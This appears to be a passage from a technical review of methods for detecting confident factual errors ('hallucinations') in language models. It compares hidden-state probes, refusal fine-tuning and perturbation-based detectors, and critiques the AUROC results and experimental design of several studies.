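These features are hard to use in a detector because they respond to the name, whatever the model then says about it. Ferrando and colleagues count a player as known if the model gets two of his attributes right, even if it gets his birthplace wrong. The "known" features should be active for Obama whichever city the model names next. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a study of a family of Polish language models, reports that recognition of an entity appears long before reliable facts about it. A forum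 post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, gives a small example in which the model, in Arabic, confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and steering its entity features still works on this false answer.

Ferrando and colleagues also searched for a feature that directly separates right answers from wrong ones. The best one in the chat version of Gemma 2B reached an AUROC of 0.73 on questions about films, cities and songs, excluding those the model refused to answer. In ordinary text, this feature is active on sentences such as "The cause of the fire remains under investigation." It looks like a marker of missing information, so it should help detect guesses. It seems less likely to respond when the model recalls a wrong answer, but the published score doesn't separate these errors from guesses.

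### Wrong answers that look like recall

Cheang and colleagues tested this distinction on facts from Wikidata, a public database. Their 12,293 prompts cover four relations: father, mother, spouse and date of birth. Obama's birthplace is their illustration and isn't in the data. The attention-blocking test sorts the false answers into associated and unassociated errors. Mistral-7B gave 3,354 correct answers, 1,284 associated errors and 7,655 unassociated errors, and the counts for LLaMA-3-8B were close to these.

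"Recall" in this work means only that the answer came through stored links to the subject. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) makes a finer distinction, counting a fact as encoded if the model can reproduce it in at least one context that leads up to it, and as known only if the model answers correctly whatever the phrasing or direction of the question. An associated error can occur whether or not the model has encoded the correct fact, and the attention test does not distinguish the two cases.

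Cheang and colleagues then traced the steps of recall in LLaMA for all three kinds of answer. At the subject's name, the hidden states behind associated errors were about as large as those behind correct answers, while those behind unassociated errors were about 5% smaller in the middle layers. The flow of information from the name to the last token was as strong for associated errors as for correct answers, and weaker for unassociated errors.

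The clearest difference is at the last token. In the early layers, hidden states from different prompts are nearly parallel, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9 for every kind of answer. By layer 25, the similarity falls to about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated errors, but only to about 0.5 among unassociated errors. Recall probably writes information about a particular person into the last token, which makes the states diverge. A guess probably adds little such information, so its state stays close to what the sentence template alone would produce. Guesses therefore form a cluster that a classifier can easily separate, while associated errors are scattered among the correct answers. On a scale of cluster separation from −1 to 1, unassociated errors and correct answers score 0.40, and associated errors and correct answers score 0.00.

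Part of this resemblance follows from the labels. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that attention from the name must matter for associated errors, because they chose those errors on that basis. As an independent check, they corrupted the subject's hidden state, which also disrupted both associated errors and correct answers. This check is less independent than they suggest, because the subject's state can affect later tokens only through attention. The size of the subject's hidden state is better evidence, since the model computes it before the last token reads anything from it, but the difference in size is real but small.

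### What the probes detect

Cheang and colleagues trained separate probes for each kind of error, using 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors. The probes for associated errors were therefore trained specifically to distinguish those errors from correct answers.

| Signal (AUROC) | LLaMA, associated | LLaMA, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
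| Hidden state at the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 or 0.59 | 0.81 or 0.89 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 or 0.57 | 0.84 or 0.81 |

(Cheang and colleagues publish two conflicting values for some of the Mistral results. The gap between the two kinds of error is large either way.)

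The answer's probability does not help detect associated errors, and the best probe does only somewhat better. In practice, an operator would also have to train the detector on a mixture of associated and unassociated errors, because operators don't sort errors by attention before deployment. When Cheang and colleagues did this, the AUROC on unassociated errors fell from about 0.9 to about 0.8.

The row for agreement has the same pattern as the rows for probes. This makes a probe less useful as a second detector, because an agreement check has already removed many of the guesses the probe would find. The last-token probe scores higher than agreement on both kinds of error in both models, and it needs one pass through the model instead of five or ten complete answers. It may therefore be more useful as a replacement for sampling than as an addition to it.

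Such a probe could still catch some errors that sampling misses. A model that has learned nothing about a man's father might give the same common name every time because the name fits the template. The samples would agree, but the hidden state would resemble that of a guess. Cheang and colleagues found that the model spreads its probability much more widely for unassociated errors than for associated ones, so these repeated guesses are probably a minority. They do not report how many there are.

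In *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026) train a probe to predict errors before the model begins to answer. The probe reads only the prompt's hidden states and learns to give more weight to informative tokens. Its training target is the fraction of wrong answers among ten sampled for each question. On SQuAD, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.86 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.78 for the small Gemma-4-E2B. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, it reached 0.65 for Llama-2-7B.

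You can't tell from those scores which errors the probe finds. The training target is 1 whether the model wrongly answers "Chicago" ten times or names ten different wrong cities. If guesses are the more common kind of error, as in Cheang and colleagues' data, a probe can score well by recognizing only guesses.

### Teaching the model to refuse

Developers can also try to use the internal difference by training the model to decline. For each model, Cheang and colleagues replaced the false answers in 1,000 errors with refusals and left 1,000 correct answers unchanged. They fine-tuned the model on both sets, then tested it on 200 new examples of each kind.

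LLaMA refused 82% of new unassociated errors after training on unassociated errors, but only 33% of new associated errors after training on associated ones. Cheang and colleagues attribute the difference to the scatter in the hidden states. Guesses have enough in common that learning to refuse some of them carries over to others, but associated errors do not.

The model trained on unassociated errors also refused 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, and 28% of those on which it had made associated errors. With 200 examples in each group, these rates are indistinguishable. On subjects it had learned about, the tuned model refused questions as if it had no information about which answers were wrong.

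Even the 82% looks less impressive given that tradeoff, since the separate probe caught 84% of unassociated errors while flagging only 4% of correct answers. The fine-tuning was light (one pass over the data with a small set of added weights), and more of it might have worked better. But refusals are harder to adjust than a probe, whose threshold an operator can change at any time.

### Popular subjects

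Cheang and colleagues sorted their subjects into three groups by monthly Wikipedia page views. In the least popular group, 94% of answers were unassociated errors and only 5% were correct. In the most popular group, 52% were correct, 34% were unassociated errors and 14% were associated errors. So associated errors make up about 1% of the mistakes on obscure people and 29% on famous ones.

A detector of guesses would raise that share further. Suppose it has a 10% false-alarm rate and catches 28% of associated errors and 79% of the others, the rates that the bell-curve conversion gives for LLaMA. Nearly 60% of the remaining errors about the most popular subjects would then be associated errors. If people mostly ask about well-known subjects, as Cheang and colleagues suspect, users would meet these errors more often than they occur in the study's data.

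Much of the probes' signal may simply reflect how famous the subject is. Page views alone, with no access to the model, separate unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.87 for LLaMA, while the best probe reaches 0.93.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) proposes controlling for this problem by also training a plain classifier on features of the question, such as its length, year, subject area and keywords. The probe counts as evidence about the model's internals only to the extent that it beats that classifier. Most probing studies leave this control out, according to the paper.

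Popularity is the only baseline of this kind that Cheang and colleagues report. It performs at chance on associated errors, so it cannot explain the 0.69 there. The relation might explain some of it. For example, if LLaMA makes more associated errors about mothers than about spouses, a probe could score higher by detecting which of the four sentence templates the prompt uses.

### How well the result holds up

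The 0.69 might be too high for another reason. Cheang and colleagues applied their attention threshold to the false answers but kept all the correct ones. Every associated error therefore depends on the subject more than the average correct answer does. A probe that measured this dependence and nothing else could exploit the mismatch. In a simple case, half of the correct answers fall below the threshold and the other half look exactly like the errors. If the probe rates strong dependence as suspect, its AUROC is

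$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$$

without any information about truth. The actual probes probably make little use of this shortcut, because the one that reads attention to the subject scored only 0.58. Filtering the correct answers by the same threshold would settle the matter.

The last-token probe can probably be improved. It reads only the final layer, while Miftakhova and Zaytsev found the strongest signal in intermediate layers. *Not One Belief* (2026) summarizes work by Orgad and colleagues, who found that signals of truthfulness are concentrated in the answer tokens and that a model may encode the correct answer while giving a wrong one. They also found that probes for these signals transfer poorly from one dataset to another. A natural next test is to train a probe on overriding errors, where the model demonstrably has the right answer.

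The experiment is narrow in other ways. Both models date from 2024, are small by current standards, and only completed sentence stems about family members and birth dates. Short completions cannot test whether a model that reasons at length before answering might recall several candidates. Most importantly, some associated errors vary between samples, and those that never vary, which an agreement check misses, could be harder or easier for a probe to detect.

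The most direct challenge from 2026 is *PARALLAX*, which compares many detectors across several benchmarks. Most of those that read internal states performed near chance, including probes trained to predict semantic entropy. The exceptions were SAPLMA, a classifier on hidden activations, and DRIFT, which learns what changes between layers. Each averaged an AUROC of 0.88 across twelve models on the HaluBench benchmark. The paper concludes that detection has to use internal states because token probabilities fail.

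On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, DRIFT reached an AUROC of 0.73 and token probability reached 0.54. Cheang and colleagues measured similar values, 0.69 and 0.49, on LLaMA's associated errors, using different detectors and questions. The similarity may be a coincidence, because TruthfulQA does not select for errors that a given model repeats. But both results suggest that hidden states contain some information about wrong answers that the output probabilities lack. By the bell-curve conversion, a detector with an AUROC of 0.73 would catch about a third of the errors at a 10% false-alarm rate.

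## Training a probe on confident errors

A probe that mostly detects guessing misses recalled errors, so the obvious alternative is to train one on the errors that agreement misses. Simhi and colleagues did this with overriding errors. Both the errors and the correct answers in their data come from questions that the model answers correctly when asked plainly, so the probe can't succeed by detecting that the model has learned nothing about the subject. Detecting that lack of knowledge seems to explain most of the success of the probes that Cheang and colleagues tested.

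### From saved answers to a classifier

Training such a probe takes five steps:

1. Put questions with known answers to the model, in the kinds of prompt that users will write, and save its answers.
2. Label each answer true or false, and mark the false ones that are confident, for example because ten samples agree.
3. Run the model over each question and answer, and save the hidden state at one layer and one token.
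4. Fit a logistic regression to the saved states.
5. On questions kept out of training, find the score that only 10% of correct answers exceed, and use it as the threshold.

Logistic regression gives every number in the hidden state a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability:

$$P(\text{false} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ is the list of weights and $b$ is a constant. Once the states are saved to disk, fitting the probe takes little compute, and checking a new answer adds almost nothing to the compute needed to generate it.

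Simhi and colleagues read the last token at layer 15 in every model. This is about halfway up Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have 32 layers, and about a third of the way up Gemma-2-9B, which has 42. Layer 15 may be too low. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) compared layers in three Qwen3 models and found that the best one for reading a finished answer was typically 68% to 89% of the way up. They used other models and all kinds of error, so this is only a hint, but trying several layers on held-out data takes little compute.

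A bigger problem is that confident errors are scarce. With the prompt about a child's school project, Gemma-2-9B got only 375 known TriviaQA questions wrong and 17,617 right. If a fifth of those errors are confident, there are 75, and using half for training, as Simhi and colleagues do, leaves about 37. A logistic regression has a weight for each of the 3,584 numbers in Gemma's hidden state. With so few examples, it can fit the training set perfectly even if the labels are random, so only its performance on held-out questions is informative.

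### Giving confident errors more weight

In an ordinary training set, the less certain errors outnumber the confident ones and dominate the fit. Simhi and colleagues therefore trained a second probe after oversampling, which means including the same example several times. They raised confident errors to 65% of the training data. Their paper doesn't say whether the total includes the correct answers, and the two readings lead to quite different training sets. Suppose there are 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors, 200 of them confident:

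| Training set | Copies of each confident error | Errors per correct answer | Score of a neutral answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No oversampling | 1 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Confident errors are 65% of errors | 7.4 | 2.3 | 0.70 |
| Confident errors are 65% of everything | 16.7 | 4.1 | 0.81 |

An answer is neutral if its hidden state is equally common among correct answers, confident errors and other errors. A neutral answer's score rises only because the training set now contains more errors, so an operator who flags everything above 0.5 would get many more false alarms. Setting the threshold by the false-alarm rate on held-out answers kept in their natural proportions removes this effect.

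What remains is a change in what the probe looks for. The weighted sum approximates

$$s(h) = \log \frac{n_c\,p_c(h) + n_u\,p_u(h)}{n_r\,p_r(h)}$$

where $n_c$, $n_u$ and $n_r$ are the numbers of confident errors, other errors and right answers in training, counting copies, and $p_c(h)$, $p_u(h)$ and $p_r(h)$ measure how common the state $h$ is in each group. As $n_c$ grows, the fit improves on differences between confident errors and right answers, and it may get worse on the other errors. For a detector that runs after an agreement check, this is a good trade, because the check has already flagged many of the others.

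Confident errors are scarce, and duplicating them adds no new information. This is the argument for including some less certain errors, even though the reasoning above favors training on confident errors alone. If both kinds of error differ from right answers in partly the same way, the less certain ones help to estimate that shared difference. The best proportion depends on how many distinct confident errors are available, so there is no reason to treat 65% as a constant.

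### How much the training helped

The first version of *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, from February 2025, named these errors CHOKE ("certain hallucinations overriding known evidence") and offered no remedy. In it, Simhi and colleagues tested three ways to decline uncertain answers, and the one that measured sample diversity let the most errors through. The November version adds a probe that, according to its abstract, beats existing methods on such errors. *HACK*, from October 2025, describes training a probe with 65% confident errors and compares methods on base and chat versions of Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

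In *HACK*, 9% to 43% of the errors on known questions were confident, and the share depends on how certainty is measured. For the base version of Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, it was 40% when measured by the probability of the first answer token and 20% when measured by semantic entropy. The 20% figure is the relevant one for someone who already runs an agreement check.

CM-Score is the share of confident errors that a method catches. Special prompts scored lowest, followed by methods based on certainty and then an ordinary probe. The oversampled probe scored highest, beating general-purpose methods by 1% to 5%. Simhi and colleagues show the individual scores and the accuracy on correct answers only in bar charts, and they don't fix the false-alarm rate, so the results can't be converted into a recovery rate.

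A gain of this size could come from the threshold alone. For a detector with an AUROC of 0.80, the bell-curve conversion gives a recovery rate of 46% at 10% false alarms and 51% at 12%, so two extra false alarms per hundred correct answers would produce the whole improvement. Sampling error is also large for any single model, since a rate near 50% measured on 100 confident errors has a margin of about ±10 points. Averaging over six models and several prompts reduces this error, but less than if the prompts used different questions.

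Hidden states seem to carry some information about overriding errors that certainty misses. The ordinary probe gives better evidence of this than the oversampled one. It caught confident errors almost as well as errors in general, while the certainty-based methods did much worse on the confident ones. Selecting errors by certainty puts those methods at a disadvantage, but it doesn't guarantee that a probe will detect those errors well.

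It is less clear what that information is. Simhi and colleagues found that the first token of a confident error is shorter, on average, than that of a less certain one, but they have no explanation for this. They did not compare these tokens with the first tokens of correct answers, so it is unknown whether a probe could use the difference in length. A classifier trained only on the length and form of the answer would be an easy control to run.

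### Correct answers among the errors

The confident errors used to train a probe include some correct answers that were graded as wrong. To filter these out, Simhi and colleagues discarded any supposed error that contained a synonym of the reference answer, shared most of its word stems or differed from it by only a couple of letters. These and similar rules removed between 10% and 45% of the supposed errors.

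Some correct answers were still counted as errors. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* prints one confident error from each of six models, and at least two of these answers look right. For the measure of the number of different species in an area, the reference answer is "biodiversity", but the model answered "species richness", which is the standard ecological term. For the actress who played the mother in *Lost in Space*, the reference answer is June Lockhart, from the 1960s series, but the model named Molly Parker, who played the same character in the 2018 remake.

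Six hand-picked examples can't establish how often correct answers are mislabeled as errors. But if the rate is anywhere near that high, the probe is learning to flag correct answers that differ from the reference, and oversampling duplicates these mislabeled answers as often as real errors. Confident errors usually number in the hundreds per model, so someone can check all of them by hand before training, though the work is tedious.

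### Other prompts

An operator can't train a probe on every prompt users will write, so the probe has to work on wordings it hasn't seen. Simhi and colleagues tested this with a linear support vector machine, a classifier similar to logistic regression, on overriding errors regardless of the model's certainty. They used four groups of prompts: instructions to be truthful, personas such as a nervous student, a story about two students taking a test, and realistic requests for help. A probe trained on one group and tested on another came within 5% of a probe trained on that second group.

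Some of this apparently strong transfer could be recognition of familiar questions. The groups of prompts produced fairly different errors, but they still had many in common. The number of errors common to two groups, divided by the number found in either, was between 0.29 and 0.47. For groups of equal size, this means that 45% to 64% of the errors in one group recur in the other. Each probe trained on 70% of the available errors. If the experimenters split each group separately and at random, roughly a third to 45% of the errors in a test set would concern questions that the probe had already seen in training. Assigning each question to either the training set or the test set across all groups would show how much of the transfer comes from this repetition.

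Confident errors recur across prompts more often than randomly chosen errors do, so they aren't just noise. On Natural Questions, with semantic entropy as the measure of certainty, the overlap in confident errors between two realistic prompts averaged 13% to 27%, depending on the model, compared with 4% to 10% for random sets of errors of the same size. But even at 27%, fewer than half of the confident errors under one prompt are also confident errors under another, so the training data should cover many prompts.

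### Other models

Errors collected from one model are poor training data for another. Two models' overriding errors overlap by 0.09 to 0.16, which means that if both models make the same number of errors, 17% to 28% of one model's errors also occur in the other. Chance would produce an overlap of about 0.03 to 0.05 if each model independently failed on 5% to 10% of the questions. The overlap is therefore higher than chance, but using Llama's mistakes to label Gemma's answers would still miss most of Gemma's mistakes. Simhi and colleagues also report that a probe trained on a generic dataset detected a model's errors less well than one trained on that model's own answers.

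(The text of *HACK* divides the shared errors by all the questions both models know. That can't be what the figures show, because the models fail on at most 14% of known questions and the overlap reaches 0.16. The divisor must be the errors made by either model.)

The hidden states can come from a model other than the one that wrote the answer. Mrykhin and Malykh gave each model's answers to trivia questions to other models and probed those models' hidden states. Each probe tended to do best on the answers of the model it was built on. But for a given set of answers, the best detector was usually the probe on the largest model, Qwen3-32B, whichever model had written them, probably because the larger model has learned more of the facts. Their results don't separate confident errors from other errors, so they can't show whether using a larger model also helps detect the errors that agreement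 misses.

### Other subjects and longer answers

The same paper proposes a stronger probe, which inserts a few extra vectors into the model's input, usually at the beginning. These vectors are trained together with the classifier, while the model itself stays unchanged. They alter the hidden state that the classifier reads, so training can make true and false answers easier to tell apart.

This raised the AUROC for Qwen3-32B on TriviaQA from 0.755 to 0.868. Recovery at 10% false alarms would rise from 38% to 62% by the bell-curve conversion. The method beat a plain linear probe in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. It is much slower to train, taking about 85 minutes on one GPU for an 8-billion-parameter model on TriviaQA and about 27 hours in the slowest case. The labels record only whether an answer is right, so the improvement might come entirely from better detection of guesses.

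Neither probe worked well on new subjects. Mrykhin and Malykh trained on two of three datasets (trivia, school mathematics and medical exam questions) and tested on the third, using Gemma 3 12B. The plain probe had an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.57, and the new one between 0.52 and 0.63. At an AUROC of 0.63, a probe would catch about 20% of errors while wrongly flagging 10% of correct answers, whereas random flagging would catch 10% of errors. These datasets probably differ more than the topics in a typical deployment would, because they vary in answer format as well as subject. Still, an operator who wants a probe for medical questions should collect medical errors to train it.

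Confident errors are harder to collect when answers run to several paragraphs, because there is no single reference answer to compare with. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities*, Obeso and colleagues (2025) label names, dates and similar details in long answers according to whether web sources support them. In one legal answer, they label "BlackBerry Curve 8330" as fabricated. They then train probes on these labels to score each token. Besides single entities, the probes sometimes flag a whole invented detail, such as where an event took place.

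An exact phone model seems like a detail that would change if the language model wrote the answer again. The labels don't record this, because they count any unsupported detail as an error, whether or not the model would repeat it. To separate repeated errors from those that change, a tester could turn each flagged detail into a question, sample ten answers and look at the probe's scores on the details that stay the same.

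An advantage of web labels over the knowledge test in *HACK* is that they don't depend on the model's answers under other prompts, so they can include errors on facts the model never gets right.

### Errors without added text

Simhi and colleagues say a main limitation of their work is that they induced the errors. Every error in their data follows a prompt they chose, and errors in ordinary use may have other causes.

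Some evidence suggests that models often fail on facts they have learned. Across Qwen and Llama models from 0.8 to 72 billion parameters, *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) found that the correct answer already had substantial probability in 16% to 47% of the chat versions' errors, and this share rose with model size. Most of these probably aren't confident errors, because sampling would usually reveal some disagreement. If the correct answer has a probability of 30%, for example, ten samples will all miss it only about 3% of the time.

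The model's false beliefs are the larger gap, because the knowledge test excludes them from both the training set and the test set. A probe trained on overriding errors may work by detecting a conflict between the model's answer and a correct answer the model has stored. If the model has stored only the wrong answer, that conflict doesn't exist.

The knowledge test, which makes six attempts at each question, can classify a fact as unknown even when the model has some internal knowledge of it. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) found questions for which a model's internal states rank the correct answer above every wrong one tested, yet the model doesn't produce it once in 1,000 samples. Some errors that look like held false beliefs may therefore involve the same conflict as overriding errors. A direct test would run a probe trained on overriding errors, with its threshold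 unchanged, on errors that persist under every wording. If the probe flagged these errors no more often than it flags correct answers, it would be useless for detecting held false beliefs.

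## Disturbing the input to expose a fragile answer

The probes described so far read a model's hidden states while it answers a question as asked. A detector can also disturb the question or the computation and measure the effect. The hypothesis is that a confident error depends on fewer learned associations than a fact does. A well-known fact is usually stated in many different ways in training text, so many associations lead the model to it. A false answer may depend on a single strong association, so a small disturbance should affect it more. Resampling can't show this difference because every sample comes from the same probabilities for the same input.

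### Measuring gradients under noise

Liew and colleagues disturb the embeddings, the vectors that represent the question's tokens as they enter the model, and look at the gradient of the loss. The loss is the negative log-probability of the model's own answer. The gradient shows which small changes to the model's weights would raise this loss fastest, and how fast. They don't check whether the answer changes, because by their definition a confident error (a "stubborn hallucination") keeps nearly the same output probabilities under a little noise, just as a fact does.

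Any confident answer has a low loss. Liew and colleagues expect the loss on a fact to stay low when the weights shift slightly, which they call a flat minimum. They expect the loss on a confident error to rise steeply, because the model memorized the error from sparse or noisy text. The standard measure of this steepness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, but computing it for every answer would be far too slow. Their substitute has five steps:

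1. Take the model's most likely answer, such as "Inception was directed by Christopher Nolan".
2. Find the key entity, "Christopher Nolan", with a separate named-entity recognizer, and leave all other words out of the loss.
3. Compute the gradient of that loss for the weights of the last transformer block, the model's final layer.
4. Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every number in the question's embeddings, and compute the gradient again for the same answer.
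5. Combine the two gradients into a score:

$$S = \|g_{\text{clean}}\|_2 \cdot \big(1 - \cos(g_{\text{clean}},\, g_{\text{noisy}})\big)$$

The score is the length of the clean gradient multiplied by one minus the cosine of the angle between the clean and noisy gradients. The second factor is 0 if the noise leaves the gradient's direction unchanged and 1 if the two gradients are at right angles. For a clean gradient of length 50, a cosine of 0.9 gives a score of 5 and a cosine of 0.2 gives 40.

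When asked for the world's first teletext service, Llama-3-8B answered "Oracle", which scored 87. The right answer is Ceefax. Two correct answers, "troposphere" and "73" (the number of constituency members in the Scottish Parliament), scored 20 and 4. The highest score among the published examples was 102, for answering "GED" when asked what certificate people often earn after graduating from high school. The reference answer there is "elementary school education certificate", so that example is weak evidence about the detector.

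On the subset of questions with mostly agreeing samples, the method had the highest AUROC in all six combinations of model and dataset:

| Model and questions | Gradient sensitivity | Semantic entropy | Best of six baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, TriviaQA | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Llama-2-7B, SQuAD | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Llama-2-7B, Natural Questions | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
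| Llama-3-8B, SQuAD | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3-8B, Natural Questions | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.76 |

These values correspond to recovery rates of 29% to 43% at 10% false alarms under the bell-curve conversion, compared with 16% to 32% for semantic entropy. The lead over the best baseline is large only on SQuAD, where it is nearly 12 points for both models. On the other datasets it is between half a point and three points. Liew and colleagues describe SQuAD as a test of grounding answers in a supplied passage, so some of the errors there may be misreadings of the passage rather than false memories.

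### What the gradient score may be measuring

The mathematical argument for the score assumes that the clean gradient is zero, as it would be exactly at a minimum. Under that assumption, the noisy gradient can't be longer than the largest eigenvalue times the size of the disturbance, so a sharp minimum allows a long noisy gradient but doesn't guarantee one. However, the length of the clean gradient is a factor in the score, so if the assumption held, every answer would score zero.

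In practice the clean gradient isn't zero, and its length depends on the model's confidence. Suppose the answer is a single token with probability $p$. The derivative of the loss with respect to that token's logit, its raw score before conversion to a probability, is $p - 1$. The size of this derivative is 0.01 at a probability of 99% and 0.20 at 80%. Other things being equal, the less confident answer scores twenty times as high even if noise affects both answers equally.

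Liew and colleagues also tested the link to sharpness directly. They took 50 facts and 50 confident errors from TriviaQA, all with a probability above 80%, and computed the largest eigenvalue for each. It averaged 2.5 times as high for the errors and had a correlation of 0.855 with the score. This is the best evidence for the hypothesis, but confidence could explain part of the result. If there are only two possible tokens, the second derivative of the loss is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.16 at 80% and 0.01 at 99%. Sharpness and score both fall as confidence rises, so they would be correlated even if neither contained any information beyond confidence. Comparing facts and errors with the same probability would separate the two explanations.

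Confidence probably doesn't fully explain the gradient score's performance. An entropy score based on token probabilities had an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.66 on the same subset. But that score covers every word of the answer, while the gradient score covers only the entity. On unfiltered questions, restricting the gradient score to the entity raised its AUROC by as much as 8 points, and none of the baselines were restricted this way. A fairer baseline would be the probability of the entity alone.

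Another doubt is that the mathematical argument covers only small disturbances. At the default setting, the noise is 8 times as long as the embeddings for Llama-2, 14 times for Llama-3 and 47 times for Mistral. Noise this strong probably makes the question unreadable. If so, the noisy gradient may have little in common with the clean one for facts and errors alike. The second factor would then be close to 1 for every answer, and the score would be little more than the length of the clean gradient. Liew and colleagues varied the layer, the noise level and the kind of disturbance, but they didn't test the clean gradient alone as a control, which would take little compute.

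The paper reports that performance varies by less than 2% as the noise level rises from 0.001 to 1. That is true on TriviaQA, but for Llama-2 on SQuAD the AUROC is 0.78, 0.74, 0.69 and 0.80 as the noise increases tenfold each time, a spread of over ten points with no clear trend. The default level gave the lowest AUROC in four of the six combinations tested, so it was not chosen to make the method look better. The comparison of different disturbances is harder to interpret because the prompt "Please answer this:" and embedding noise have the same AUROC to four decimal places in all six columns. This looks like a copying error or a single run reported twice.

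Liew and colleagues expect false alarms on rare facts, because a true fact that a model memorized from a handful of documents may also sit in a sharp minimum. They consider this acceptable caution when the stakes are high, but the false alarms would still be a nuisance to anyone who mostly asks about obscure subjects.

If the hypothesis is right, the method should also miss false answers with broad support, such as a misconception that many documents repeat or an answer based on a strong link between Obama and Chicago. Yet on TruthfulQA, which was designed to test common falsehoods, its AUROC was 0.66 to 0.70 across three models. Either the models' support for these misconceptions is narrower than it seems, or the score detects something other than narrow support.

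The method requires access to the model's weights and an answer built around a named entity, so it does not apply to code or most abstract reasoning. In the published timings on TriviaQA, it took two to two and a half times as long as the entropy baselines.

### Adding noise inside the network

A simpler approach is to let noise change the answers and then measure how much they disagree. In *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025) add random numbers between 0 and a small maximum, such as 0.07, to the activations of the MLP blocks in roughly the top third of the layers. They draw ten answers, each with its own noise, and compute their entropy. For each answer, they use the same noise across layers because independent noise might cancel out.

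The justification for adding noise is Bayesian. Many slightly different sets of weights would fit the training data about equally well, and if the data determine the answer to a question, all of these models should agree on it. Adding noise to the activations is roughly equivalent to changing some of the weights, so each noisy sample can be treated as an answer from a different plausible model. If noise changed three of ten "Chicago" answers to "Honolulu", the entropy would rise from 0 to 0.61, but if all ten stayed the same, the error would go unnoticed.

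Across six small models, the noise raised AUROC by 2 to 7 points on grade-school mathematics but by at most 2 points on TriviaQA, where the gain for one model was almost zero. Liu and colleagues suggest that mathematics benefits more because uncertainty builds up over several reasoning steps.

These averages cover all errors, so they don't show whether the noise exposed any errors the model had been repeating. If the model repeats a fifth of its errors, a 2-point rise could come from a 10-point gain on those, or entirely from errors where the answers already varied between samples.

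Liu and colleagues also shuffled the solved examples in the prompt. For Llama-3.2-3B on TriviaQA, this raised the AUROC from 0.774 to 0.783. Internal noise alone gave 0.785, and the two together gave 0.792.

### Removing the phrase that drives an answer

Random noise disturbs all parts of a question alike. Tong and colleagues instead remove particular phrases, because they think a model errs when a misleading association in the question outweighs the one that leads to the right answer.

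In Tong and colleagues' main example, the model has to choose between Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart. The prompt describes a musician who recorded for Warner Bros. Records but was not associated with an act called the All-Stars. Both men recorded for the label, but Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, so the answer must be Stewart. The model picks Clapton. The researchers suggest that training text links the label more strongly to Clapton, and that this link outweighs the clue that rules him out.

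To find the responsible phrase, they measure how strongly the model prefers one name and how much each phrase contributes:

$$m(x) = \ell(y_c \mid x) - \ell(y_a \mid x), \qquad u_s = m(x) - m(x \setminus s)$$

Here $y_c$ is the answer the model chose, $y_a$ is the alternative, and $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. The prompt $x \setminus s$ is the original with the phrase $s$ blanked out by replacing the embedding of each token in $s$ with the model's average embedding. A positive $u_s$ means the phrase supports the chosen answer.

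The detector splits the prompt into two-word spans and computes $u_s$ for each. It deletes the span with the largest effect in either direction, then repeats the whole scan on the shortened prompt. (An overview figure in the paper describes generating a new answer at this point, but the detector itself keeps scoring the original pair.)

In the Clapton case, "Warner Bros." should have a large positive effect. Without it, the All-Stars clue should dominate and the model should prefer Stewart. If the model had correctly chosen Stewart, the All-Stars clue would have been the influential phrase. Deleting that clue would leave a record label that fits both men, so the model would end up near a tie instead of favoring Clapton.

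In two published examples, removing a phrase from the input changed how the model scored two candidate answers. In the first, the model scored Peter Higgs 0.67 higher than the correct answer, Stephen Hawking, which makes each token of the wrong name about twice as likely on average. With the phrase "received an honorary doctorate" removed, it scored Hawking 0.33 higher. In the second, the model scored the correct answer, Shinya Yamanaka, 1.63 higher than the alternative, and removing a reference to the Canada Gairdner award reduced that margin to 0.01.

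Tong and colleagues then tested the effect on 91 wrong answers, drawing ten new answers to each question under each condition. With nothing removed, 38% of the new answers were right. Blanking out the phrase that supported the wrong answer raised this to 52%, blanking out the phrase that supported the right answer cut it to 15%, and blanking out a random phrase of the same length left it at 38%. The method therefore finds phrases that push in the predicted direction. But since the model already gave the right answer in 38% of samples with nothing removed, sampling would have exposed many of these errors without it.

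The measurements also count against the simplest form of the narrow-support hypothesis. Blanking out a descriptive phrase, such as an award or a university, shifted the model's preference by an average of 0.45 when its answer was wrong and 0.50 when it was right, so the errors were no more fragile than the correct answers. This may hold only for questions like these, where the right answer depends on every detail, but it explains why the detector needs the direction of the shift as well as its size.

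### How much the removal contributes

The final detector is a logistic regression on 127 numbers, including the preferences before and after each removal and condensed hidden states from the original and disturbed prompts. Tong and colleagues tested it mainly on ScientistQA, where the model chooses between two scientists to answer each question. They singled out the questions for which the model had passed a separate test on the relevant facts.

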